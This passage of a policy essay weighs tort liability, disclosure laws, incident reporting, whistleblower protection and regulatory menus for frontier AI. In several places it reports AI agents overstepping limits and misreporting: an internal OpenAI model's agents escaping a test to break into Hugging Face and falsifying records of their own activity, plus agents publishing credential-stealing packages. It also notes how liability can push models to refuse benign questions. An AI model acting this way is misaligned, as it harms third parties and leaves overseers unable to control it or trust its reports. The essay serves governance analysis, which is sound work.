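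**Knowledge.** Frontier developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability, but they may not know enough. Weil himself calls AI safety an unsolved technical problem. In the worked example, the developer knew that the precaution would reduce the risk from 4 percent to 1 percent, but no developer has such figures for a model that behaves in unexpected ways. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that if developers' estimates vary widely, the developers most eager to release may be those that most underestimate the danger.

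Liability can also discourage developers from learning about risks. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, a plaintiff can use the results to prove causation, or to seek punitive damages because the company knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling for frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Makers of toxic chemicals had the same incentive, but regulators could order them to test.

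Large developers can pay damages for most accidents but not for the largest harms, for which they are judgment-proof. A small company that adapts someone else's model may be judgment-proof for much smaller harms.

The chance that a developer is sued varies greatly with the harm. After the July 2026 break-in, the victim could identify the developer because OpenAI disclosed what had happened. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out. Even if she does, she may not be able to tell which model was used, and the developer can blame a business that modified the model.

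**Administrative cost.** Courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to write and enforce rules for everyone. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that liability may therefore be cheaper than regulation for very improbable events. This advantage is large for ladders, which have millions of users, but smaller for frontier AI because a regulator would have only a handful of developers to supervise. Lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and because most settle, courts produce few rulings from which other developers can learn.

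Together, the four determinants support giving liability a substantial role in AI safety, but not relying on it alone. Shavell reached a similar result for accidents in general in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). In his model, regulators know too little and injurers sometimes escape payment, so the best policy usually combines liability with regulation.

Liability has other advantages that his list leaves out. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that many separate courts may be harder for an industry to capture than one agency. Courts can also decide what counted as reasonable care at the time of an accident, so nobody has to rewrite a rule whenever the technology changes. Van der Merwe and colleagues still regard liability as a supplement to regulation, useful mainly until Congress creates something better. Weil disagreed in his reply, *Tort Law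 Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

### Negligence or strict liability

American judges often decide whether a defendant was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In the worked example, the precaution costs $20 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, so a developer is negligent if it omits the precaution but pays nothing if it takes the precaution and the disaster happens anyway.

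Negligence can encourage precaution better than strict liability when some victims do not sue. If half of them sue successfully, a developer that omits the precaution expects to pay $20 million in damages. Taking the precaution also costs $20 million but leaves the developer owing nothing, so the two choices cost the same. Under strict liability, omitting the precaution was $5 million cheaper. Negligence has this advantage only if the court can identify the missing precaution and makes the careless developer pay for the whole harm.

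The disadvantage of negligence is that victims bear the risk that remains after the developer takes the precaution. Suppose the release would earn the developer $5 million after paying for the precaution, but would still have a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm to outsiders. Their expected loss is $10 million. Under negligence the developer would go ahead, at an expected net loss to society of $5 million. Under strict liability the developer would expect to pay the $10 million and would cancel the release.

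Weil's case for strict liability rests on this gap. When a driver hits someone, he argues, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver needed such a large car. Likewise, a developer that performs all the usual tests would probably escape liability if someone bypassed its safeguards and used its system to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil would extend this to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

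Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find an activity itself negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer could be negligent simply for releasing a model whose dangers it could not control. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

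Weil is probably right that the law allows such a finding, but it is less clear how often juries would make one, especially in his example, where the developer did what its competitors did. Following industry custom is strong evidence of care, though it does not settle the question. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution.

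Ramakrishnan's stronger argument concerns external benefits. Suppose the release in the example also gives users $20 million of benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Society would then gain $15 million from it ($5 million in profit plus $20 million in benefits, less $10 million in expected harm). Under strict liability the developer would still cancel it, because it would pay for all the harm and collect only some of the benefit.

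The same problem can affect individual answers. If a developer has to pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a common medicine, it has reason to train the model to refuse such questions, including the many that come from worried parents. Weil responds that governments should subsidise activities with external benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not reduce the developer's incentive to refuse the dosage question. A subsidy for particular useful answers could work, but he thinks legislatures are unlikely to enact one and that administering it would take a great deal of expertise.

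Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest another way to protect innovation that benefits others. Regulators could set safety standards in advance, and companies that met them would pay smaller damages or none. But a company protected this way has less reason to exceed the standard. For frontier AI, van der Merwe and colleagues fear that safety practices would stop improving while the field is still young.

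The external-benefits argument is strong for tutoring, medical advice and security tools, where one capability serves both honest users and criminals, but weak for an agent that escapes from a developer's own test and breaks into another company. Strict liability for escapes would make such tests more expensive, but it would not lead developers to make their models refuse users' questions. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for containment failures than for misuse.

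Courts might not classify frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. They have generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous products such as guns, and an influential modern summary of American law excludes activities in common use. Few companies train frontier models today, but the argument that training them is unusual will weaken as more companies learn to do it. A legislature could ignore these obstacles, but it would still have to say which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between finding flaws in software and attacking it.

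### An adapted negligence rule

Ordinary negligence law also has gaps. It imposes a broad duty to avoid injuring people or damaging property, but only a narrow duty to avoid causing financial loss or emotional distress. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim. Nobody else may be liable either, since the agent is not a legal person. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a serious wrong or a crime if a human did it. For agents that break into other people's systems, he suggests that courts could borrow from computer-crime law. This would help a victim in Hugging Face's position if its losses were purely financial.

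His other change concerns proof. Suppose a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself. The family could probably find evidence eventually that the developer was careless, but the search would be expensive, and many of the experts who could explain the evidence have worked for frontier developers or depend on them for access to models. Under Ramakrishnan's "behavioural malfunction" doctrine, proof that the model's behaviour was plainly defective would be enough to let a jury decide whether the developer had been careful. A stricter version would require the developer to prove that it had been.

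Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability confined to egregious malfunctions would largely avoid his objection about external benefits, because such malfunctions are strong evidence of carelessness. He still prefers negligence, partly because it gives a developer near insolvency a better reason to take care. For these malfunctions, the practical difference between strict liability and negligence is whether a developer can avoid paying by showing that it did everything reasonable.

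Product liability, the law on defective goods, lies between the two rules. A plaintiff must show that a product was defective, and the test for a defect is sometimes strict and sometimes close to negligence. California, for example, lets a plaintiff win if a product's design caused the injury and the maker cannot show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case over a chatbot's alleged harm to a teenager, a federal court in Florida held that the chatbot was a product, and the parties later settled.

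Product liability covers only things that a company sells or distributes. It would not cover the escape of a model that a developer used internally, or the theft of a model's parameters from a developer's servers. It would probably not cover an open model that a developer gave away without a commercial motive. Negligence law can apply in all three cases.

| Rule | What the victim must prove about the developer | Does it cover an escape from an internal test? | Main drawback |
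|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Yes | Victims bear the harm that remains despite reasonable care |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The dangerous activity caused the harm | Yes, if a court or legislature classifies the activity this way | Developers may withhold useful capabilities |
| Product liability | It sold or distributed a defective product that caused the harm | No | Several routes to serious harm fall outside it |

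### Proving the cause

A victim suing for negligence must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. It is not enough to show that the developer was careless and that its model caused the injury. Weil thinks many claims will fail on this requirement, because nobody can trace through a model's parameters how a missing test led to a harmful answer.

In the worked example, a hundred similar releases would cause four disasters on average without the precaution and one with it. If a developer omits the precaution and a disaster follows, there is a 75 percent chance that the precaution would have prevented it, so a victim can meet the civil standard of "more likely than not". If the precaution had only reduced the risk from 4 percent to 3, that chance would be 25 percent, and every victim would lose their case. The developer would then save money by leaving the precaution out.

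Courts have relaxed this requirement before. A federal appeals court ruled in 1998 that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to treat AI cases the same way when the evidence of carelessness is strong. That would help a family suing over a chatbot conversation, because the family has the transcript, but it would be less help to a cyberattack victim who cannot show that the attacker used a particular model.

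The need to prove causation may also give developers a perverse incentive to release models openly. A company can log what people do with a model on its own servers, but usually not what they do once they have downloaded its parameters. Open release may therefore make misuse more likely and reduce the chance that anyone can prove it. Negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can find that the developer was careless to release the model openly. Strict liability does not, because it applies whether or not the developer was careless.

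### Misuse by third parties

When a criminal uses a model to hurt someone, the victim can sue the criminal, but the criminal may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. The developer may also have been able to prevent the harm at little expense. American courts generally don't hold a company liable for a third party's misuse that the company could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that frontier developers will find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen misuse, because many of them have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible.

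Foreseeability is a flexible standard, however, and courts have sometimes shielded gun makers from suits over easily foreseeable misuse. State laws differ, so a developer might be liable for an attack in one state but not in another. Congress can also bar such claims, as it largely did for gun makers in 2005.

Strict liability for all misuse would go too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would hold a human teacher responsible for such a theft. The case for liability is much stronger when a developer fails to secure something that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. In 2008 Florida's supreme court held that an organisation that holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A developer that stored a comparably dangerous model on a poorly protected server would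 be in a similar position.

### Diffuse harms

Some externalities have no suitable plaintiff. If AI-generated falsehoods distort an election, every voter loses something, but none has an injury that a court would recognise. Weil, who wants liability to be the main policy instrument, concedes this but doubts that the harm is large. He also accepts that liability can't cover harms that arise through long chains of influence. A company that publishes an advanced open model may push its rivals into hasty releases, but someone injured by a rival's model could not plausibly sue the first company.

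Fraud that takes $50 from each of a million people is different, because the loss is concrete and the only obstacle is that each victim has too little to gain from suing. Class actions, in which one case covers many victims, can help if the victims can identify the developer. If they cannot, the harm resembles air pollution, for which Shavell suspected that a tax would work better than lawsuits. But a pollution tax needs a unit that does roughly the same harm each time, such as a tonne of sulphur dioxide, and AI use has no such unit. Requiring safeguards by law in advance is more realistic.

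### Deepwater Horizon

The largest marine oil spill in American history was in many ways well suited to liability. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The workers took part in the venture through their jobs, but the fishermen and hotel owners along the coast had no part in it, so their losses were a textbook externality. The victims knew who was responsible, and BP was rich enough to pay.

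The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required a company responsible for a spill from an offshore well to pay all the clean-up costs, but capped its liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, at $75 million. The cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules, and states could impose their own liability. BP waived the cap within weeks and promised a $20 billion fund for claims. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, and in 2015 it agreed to pay about $20.8 billion to settle with the federal government and the Gulf states. By early 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up, fines and compensation.

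Liability shifted an enormous loss from the Gulf coast to BP, but it had not prevented the Deepwater Horizon spill. The presidential commission on the accident found that many of the decisions that increased the danger had also saved the companies involved time and money. On the day of the explosion, for instance, BP sent home a crew ready to run a further test on the cement sealing the well.

The $75 million cap may have contributed, because it would have protected a company that was negligent but not grossly negligent. It is unlikely to be the main explanation, since a company of BP's size already risked losing far more than that through clean-up costs, fines and the exceptions to the cap. The commission's chief counsel said he had not seen anyone knowingly give up safety to save money. If nobody did, the decision-makers did not think they were taking a billion-dollar risk. Damages change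 behaviour only if someone recognises the danger in time and has the authority to act on it.

The spill did change how much other oil companies thought they could lose. Within months, several of them committed $1 billion to equipment for capping deep-water blowouts. But the government also tightened its drilling rules and reorganised the responsible agency, so it is hard to say how much of any later improvement came from fear of lawsuits.

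A frontier developer could repeat BP's mistake. Its engineers may be under pressure to finish a test or meet a release date, and they may have seen many earlier tests end without harm. The developer also has less experience to draw on than BP did, since the oil industry had known for decades that wells can blow out.

### Where liability fits

Liability suits AI externalities whose victims know that AI harmed them, can trace the harm to a developer and lost no more than the developer can pay. Escapes from a developer's own tests meet these conditions when good logs exist, as do attacks by agents a developer runs itself. Strict liability would also suppress the fewest benefits in these cases. For injuries from malfunctioning chatbots and agents, negligence with Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would give developers most of the incentive that strict liability would, and still let them offer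 medical or legal advice. Misuse calls for ordinary negligence, with a demanding standard of care for the most dangerous capabilities.

Liability works poorly against anonymous attacks that use open models, and it can do almost nothing about damage to elections or public debate. It also does too little to prevent catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he believed that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that regulation before harm occurs had become urgent.

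Even where liability is the right instrument, it leaves developers a reason not to look for risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had failed to investigate or report the risk, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. But these damages would come only after a victim had won in court, so no one would learn of a danger from them before it caused harm.

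## Information asymmetries and disclosure

A developer usually knows more about its models than customers, officials or the public do, and a disclosure law can make it share what it knows. But the law cannot help if the developer lacks the information too. Outsiders may not be able to tell which of three situations they are in.

| Situation | Who knows | Example | Can disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
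| Hidden quality | The developer knows the model's flaws and buyers do not | Private tests show that a model often invents legal citations | Yes |
| Hidden conduct | The developer knows what it is doing and the regulator does not | A developer skips a safety test it promised to run | Yes, if someone can catch false reports |
| Shared ignorance | Nobody knows | No existing test can settle whether a model could carry out a major cyberattack alone | No, until someone finds out |

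### Hidden quality

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that a market can collapse when only sellers know the quality of their goods. His example was used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). In a simple version of his model, owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, with every value equally likely, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every sale would therefore benefit both sides.

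But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at a single price, *p*. Only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 0.75*p* to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse to pay *p*, whatever *p* is. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average value falls too.

Information asymmetry has not made the market for AI models collapse, because buyers can try a model first and soon notice if it is slow or writes bad code. They are much less likely to notice a fault that appears once in a million conversations. A developer that spends more on preventing rare faults can't charge more for its model, because buyers can't distinguish it from a rival's. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk also keeps many large companies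 from adopting AI.

Akerlof pointed out that guarantees can help, since they cost more for sellers whose goods are bad. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers already promise to cover customers' losses without limit to keep up their sales. These promises don't protect people outside the contract.

In theory, sellers of good products should disclose their quality without a law requiring it. The owner of the best car can prove its quality, which gives the second-best owner a reason to do the same, and so on until only the owners of the worst cars stay silent. This works only if quality is easy to prove and buyers are suspicious of silence. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, published in 2021, people with bad news often withheld it, and the people they were dealing with were not suspicious enough. AI buyers have even less reason to be suspicious of a missing safety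 result, because developers run different tests and the missing result may mean only that nobody ran that test.

### Hidden conduct

A regulator often needs to know what a company is doing as well as what it sells. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Fryer points out that regulators often can't observe a company's costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that the company takes advantage of this. For example, a developer might leave an unreleased model poorly guarded or give its agents more freedom inside the company than its safety plan allows.

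Requiring a developer to report its conduct can improve that conduct, because the developer can change what it does before it has to report. But the developer can also lie, and the fine for lying, like damages, must rise as the chance of being caught falls. If faking a test result saves $10 million, the fine must exceed $100 million to deter the lie when the regulator would catch one such lie in ten, but only $20 million when it would catch half. Outside checks on disclosures can therefore make very large fines unnecessary by catching more lies.

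### When the developer does not know either

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has documented how hard it is becoming to measure what they can do. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that its test suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In March Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them.

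METR then added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks can recover some of the lost precision, but they require increasing amounts of expert work. Two people each attempting fifty 32-hour tasks would work 3,200 hours in total, and those tasks would become too easy after a few more doublings of the time horizon.

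Work that requires judgement is even harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

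Regulators can be fairly confident that models are improving fast, but much less confident that a given model is above or below a fixed capability threshold. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), the estimated doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less reliable. If METR's figures for human completion times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 12-hour estimate anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

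Better access to a developer does not remove this problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times (recounted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public knows less than METR does. But researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence, so publishing all of it would not resolve the uncertainty.

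When neither developers nor officials understand a risk, research and testing are needed first, and a disclosure law can discourage both. In California, large developers must summarise their assessments of the risks from internal use, but they decide which assessments to conduct. A developer can therefore limit what officials learn by looking less thoroughly, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns. A law can reduce the incentive to do this by requiring a minimum amount of testing. LawAI also recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

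### Who can use the information

Even when a developer knows something important, disclosing it corrects the information asymmetry only if someone receives the information, understands it and can act on it. Restaurant hygiene grades seem to meet all three conditions. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter-grade cards to display in the window, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100. A diner could see the grade at the door, understand it at once and eat somewhere else if it was low.

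In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) used inspection scores, restaurant revenues and hospital admissions to study the disclosure of restaurant hygiene. They found that after disclosure, scores rose and customers began to respond to hygiene. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles compared with other Californian counties. For years this was the best-known evidence that disclosure protects health.

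In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the health result with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. The original method also produced the same "effect" in other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, so the evidence no longer supported the 20 percent figure.

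Their work does not rule out that restaurant grades change where people eat, but an earlier study by Ho of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places suggests that diners may learn little from them. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and a New York restaurant's score did little to predict its next one. AI safety ratings could have the same faults if developers helped choose the tests or if results varied from one run to the next.

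Most disclosures are much harder to use than a letter grade in a restaurant window. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reviewed the evidence on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book. They concluded that disclosure duties regularly fail to inform people or improve their decisions, because people receive too many disclosures, lack the background to understand them and often don't want to make the decision at all.

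Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. Better design can help people who do read. When the Federal Trade Commission tested mortgage forms on about 800 borrowers in 2007, they answered 61 percent of questions correctly with existing forms and 80 percent with a redesigned one. But the researchers had asked those borrowers to read the forms, which few people do unprompted.

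Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is strong against warnings to ordinary chatbot users. It is weaker against safety documents for large business customers, which can hire people to read them, and weakest against reports to a regulator, whose staff are paid to read them.

### Customers, bystanders and regulators

The same document can be useful to one audience and useless to another.

| Condition | Business customer | Bystander | Regulator |
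|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the information | If the developer publishes it or a contract requires it | Only if the developer publishes it | Also through confidential reports |
| Understands it | If it employs or hires experts | Usually only with help from journalists or researchers | If it employs enough experts |
| Can act on it | Yes, by changing supplier or demanding better terms | Hardly at all before a catastrophe | If the law gives it powers |

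A person who reads a test result showing that a new model could help someone start an epidemic cannot avoid the epidemic by using a different chatbot, because the danger comes from other people's use of the model. Publishing the result, however clearly, therefore does little to protect that person directly.

Bystanders can still put pressure on a company. Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. James Hamilton found that listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day in 1989 when the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most cut their emissions more than their competitors did. Factories report every year, so they can respond to this pressure before their next report. Public pressure could similarly improve AI developers'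 safety plans and routine testing, but it may come too late to stop a particular dangerous release.

Outside experts can also help interpret what a developer publishes. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) credits researchers, critics and even employees of rival companies with asking many of the best questions about the Hugging Face break-in. That is a good reason to publish the general facts of an incident. A confidential report is better suited to details such as an unfixed security flaw that others could exploit or research methods that competitors could copy. Anthropic gave the risk of competitors copying its methods as the reason for its redactions to METR's assessment. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full version, which would let legislators read the evidence without giving it to rivals.

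A confidential report is useful only if the agency that receives it can act on it. Guha and colleagues argue that effective disclosure requires officials who can identify the relevant information and verify it, and they warn that some duties require information nobody can collect. For example, many proposals call for a hidden watermark in AI-generated text so that readers can identify it, but experts disagree about whether text can be watermarked reliably. Tools for detecting AI text without a watermark have made mistakes, especially with writing by non-native English speakers. A duty to label all AI text might therefore lead to misleading labels.

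The agency also needs the power to investigate or order a delay when it receives a report that a model is dangerous. If it can do neither, the report hardly makes the public safer. The report may still help legislators decide which powers to grant, but that can take years.

### Incident reporting and the gap in Europe

Incident reports are among the most useful disclosures to a regulator, because an accident can reveal something even the developer did not know. They also let the regulator pool cases from several companies, each of which may have seen only one or two. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends them partly because they would inform the government without a drastic increase in its capacity. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from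 General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since adopted similar requirements.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to LawAI, this duty has a gap because legislators first wrote rules for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, and did not adapt the definition of a serious incident when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

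The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly fit any of these. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were involved, about 700 of them in the attack itself, and some falsified the records of their own activity. But nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, and "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report.

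The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI signed also counts them, but neither document binds a court. LawAI argues that courts should still accept the broader reading because the duty exists to inform regulators about dangerous models. The argument is sensible, but a developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to wait for a ruling.

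The duty may also exclude models that a developer has not put on the European market. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July during the incident, also took part. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act. If only unreleased models had taken part, the duty might not have applied.

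OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this record. OpenAI may have had other reasons, but under the current wording an outsider cannot tell whether it broke the law.

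Reporting rules can also miss incidents with more than one cause. An article in Tech Policy Press criticises draft guidance on the Act's separate reporting duty for AI systems for assuming that a single system causes each incident. If agents from several companies each contributed a little to the same failure, each company might conclude that it had nothing serious to report.

Most reporting categories in the three American states require actual harm. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the episode "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena object that a developer would need to investigate before it knew whether an episode met this test, even though the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. The reports need little more than a date and a short description, but to judge the Hugging Face break-in, officials would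 need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice the attack.

LawAI proposes that developers report events they can observe, such as an agent that gets past its controls or attacks another system, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers would also report near misses. This would capture more warnings, but it could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports on a wide range of events and detailed ones only for the most serious. That seems right, as long as officials can ask for more detail when a brief report worries them.

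Developers also need a reason to report honestly. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations they report within ten days. LawAI proposes a similar safe harbour for AI developers. Developers would still fear lawsuits, but legislators could stop victims from using the report itself in court while letting them prove the same facts with other evidence. American law already treats official air-accident reports this way. A developer that keeps reporting the same careless mistake should lose the protection.

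### Whistleblowers

When a company conceals its conduct, its employees may be the only people who know about it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees brought 17 percent of the cases to light, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent.

Of the employees who revealed fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41 percent of the cases, compared with 14 percent in other industries. A gap that large suggests that rewards matter, although the comparison is not an experiment and health care differs in other ways.

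In a public letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who reveals that a developer is using a dangerous model with weak safeguards may therefore have no protection if no law requires stronger safeguards.

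SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, partly solves this by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no other rule. But it applies only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing such risks. An engineer on another team who saw the same evidence would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The EU's protection covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, so it has the same gaps as the Act itself. Protecting anyone who reasonably believes a serious danger exists would work better, as long as they take confidential details to an agency that can examine them and don't publish them.

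### A menu of regulatory tracks

Reports and whistleblowers reveal information that a company might prefer to keep private. A regulator could also offer a menu of regulatory tracks, so that companies reveal their own risk through the track they choose. Fryer describes officials making rules for industries they don't understand, and a menu is one possible response to that problem. He works with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because the legal risk was too great, although he believes the algorithms chose more fairly than people alone.

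Regulators have used menus before. In 1990 the Federal Communications Commission offered local telephone companies two price limits. A company that accepted the stricter limit could keep more of its profits. The stricter limit therefore appealed most to companies that expected to cut costs quickly, and the Commission did not have to work out which companies those were.

Suppose one AI developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious incident and another has a 5 percent chance. Each knows its own risk, but the regulator can't tell them apart. The regulator offers them a choice of two tracks. The supervised track costs $30 million in testing and delay and carries no penalty. The fast track costs $5 million in testing and carries a $1 billion penalty if an incident occurs.

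| Developer's risk | Cost of supervised track | Expected cost of fast track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $30 million | $5 million + $10 million = $15 million | Fast |
| 5 percent | $30 million | $5 million + $50 million = $55 million | Supervised |

The fast track is cheaper whenever the chance of an incident times the penalty is less than $25 million. With any penalty between $500 million and $2.5 billion, the lower-risk developer would therefore choose the fast track and the higher-risk one would choose supervision. With a smaller penalty both would choose the fast track, and with a larger one both would choose supervision. The regulator needs a rough idea of the risks and costs, but it does not need to know which developer is which.

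The menu fails if developers misjudge their risk. A developer that believes its risk is 1 percent when it is actually 5 percent will choose the fast track, and the METR evidence suggests that such mistakes are likely. The menu also fails if a developer can't pay the full penalty. If the riskier developer had only $300 million in assets, it would expect the fast track to cost $20 million and would choose it over supervision. A regulator could exclude companies that can't cover the penalty, but that would favour the largest developers.

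Developers must also trust the regulator not to use their choice against them later. If officials imposed tougher rules on every developer that chose supervision, risky developers would start choosing the fast track to look safe. The billion-dollar penalty would also give developers on the fast track a reason to hide incidents. A safe harbour that waived the penalty for honest reports would remove that reason, but risky developers could then choose the fast track and avoid the penalty by reporting. The regulator would have to keep the penalty for serious incidents, limit the safe harbour to near misses and rely on inspections and whistleblowers to find what developers did not report.

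## Standards, audits and who knows how to be safe

Unlike a disclosure law, which leaves the response to whoever receives the information, a standard tells the developer what to do, so someone has to know what makes a model safe, or at least how to find out. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer sort standards by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in. The government can prescribe a technique, require a result, or require a process for finding and managing risks, and a single company, such as a dairy, could face all three.

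| Type of standard | Example | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Heat milk to 72°C for 15 seconds | Someone knows a technique that works for nearly every company |
| Result | Sell only milk with fewer than a set number of bacteria | Someone can measure the result before people get hurt |
| Process | Work out where contamination could happen and monitor those points | Companies know more than the regulator, and someone checks their good faith |

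An inspector can easily see whether a dairy has the right heater, but a technique standard gives the dairy no reason to look for a better method. A result standard lets the dairy choose its method. Coglianese and Lazer recommend a process standard where companies differ too much for a single technique to suit them all and the result is hard to measure. In the 1990s, American regulators imposed a process standard on seafood processors, whose products and hazards vary. Inspectors could not test every fish.

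### Which conditions frontier AI meets

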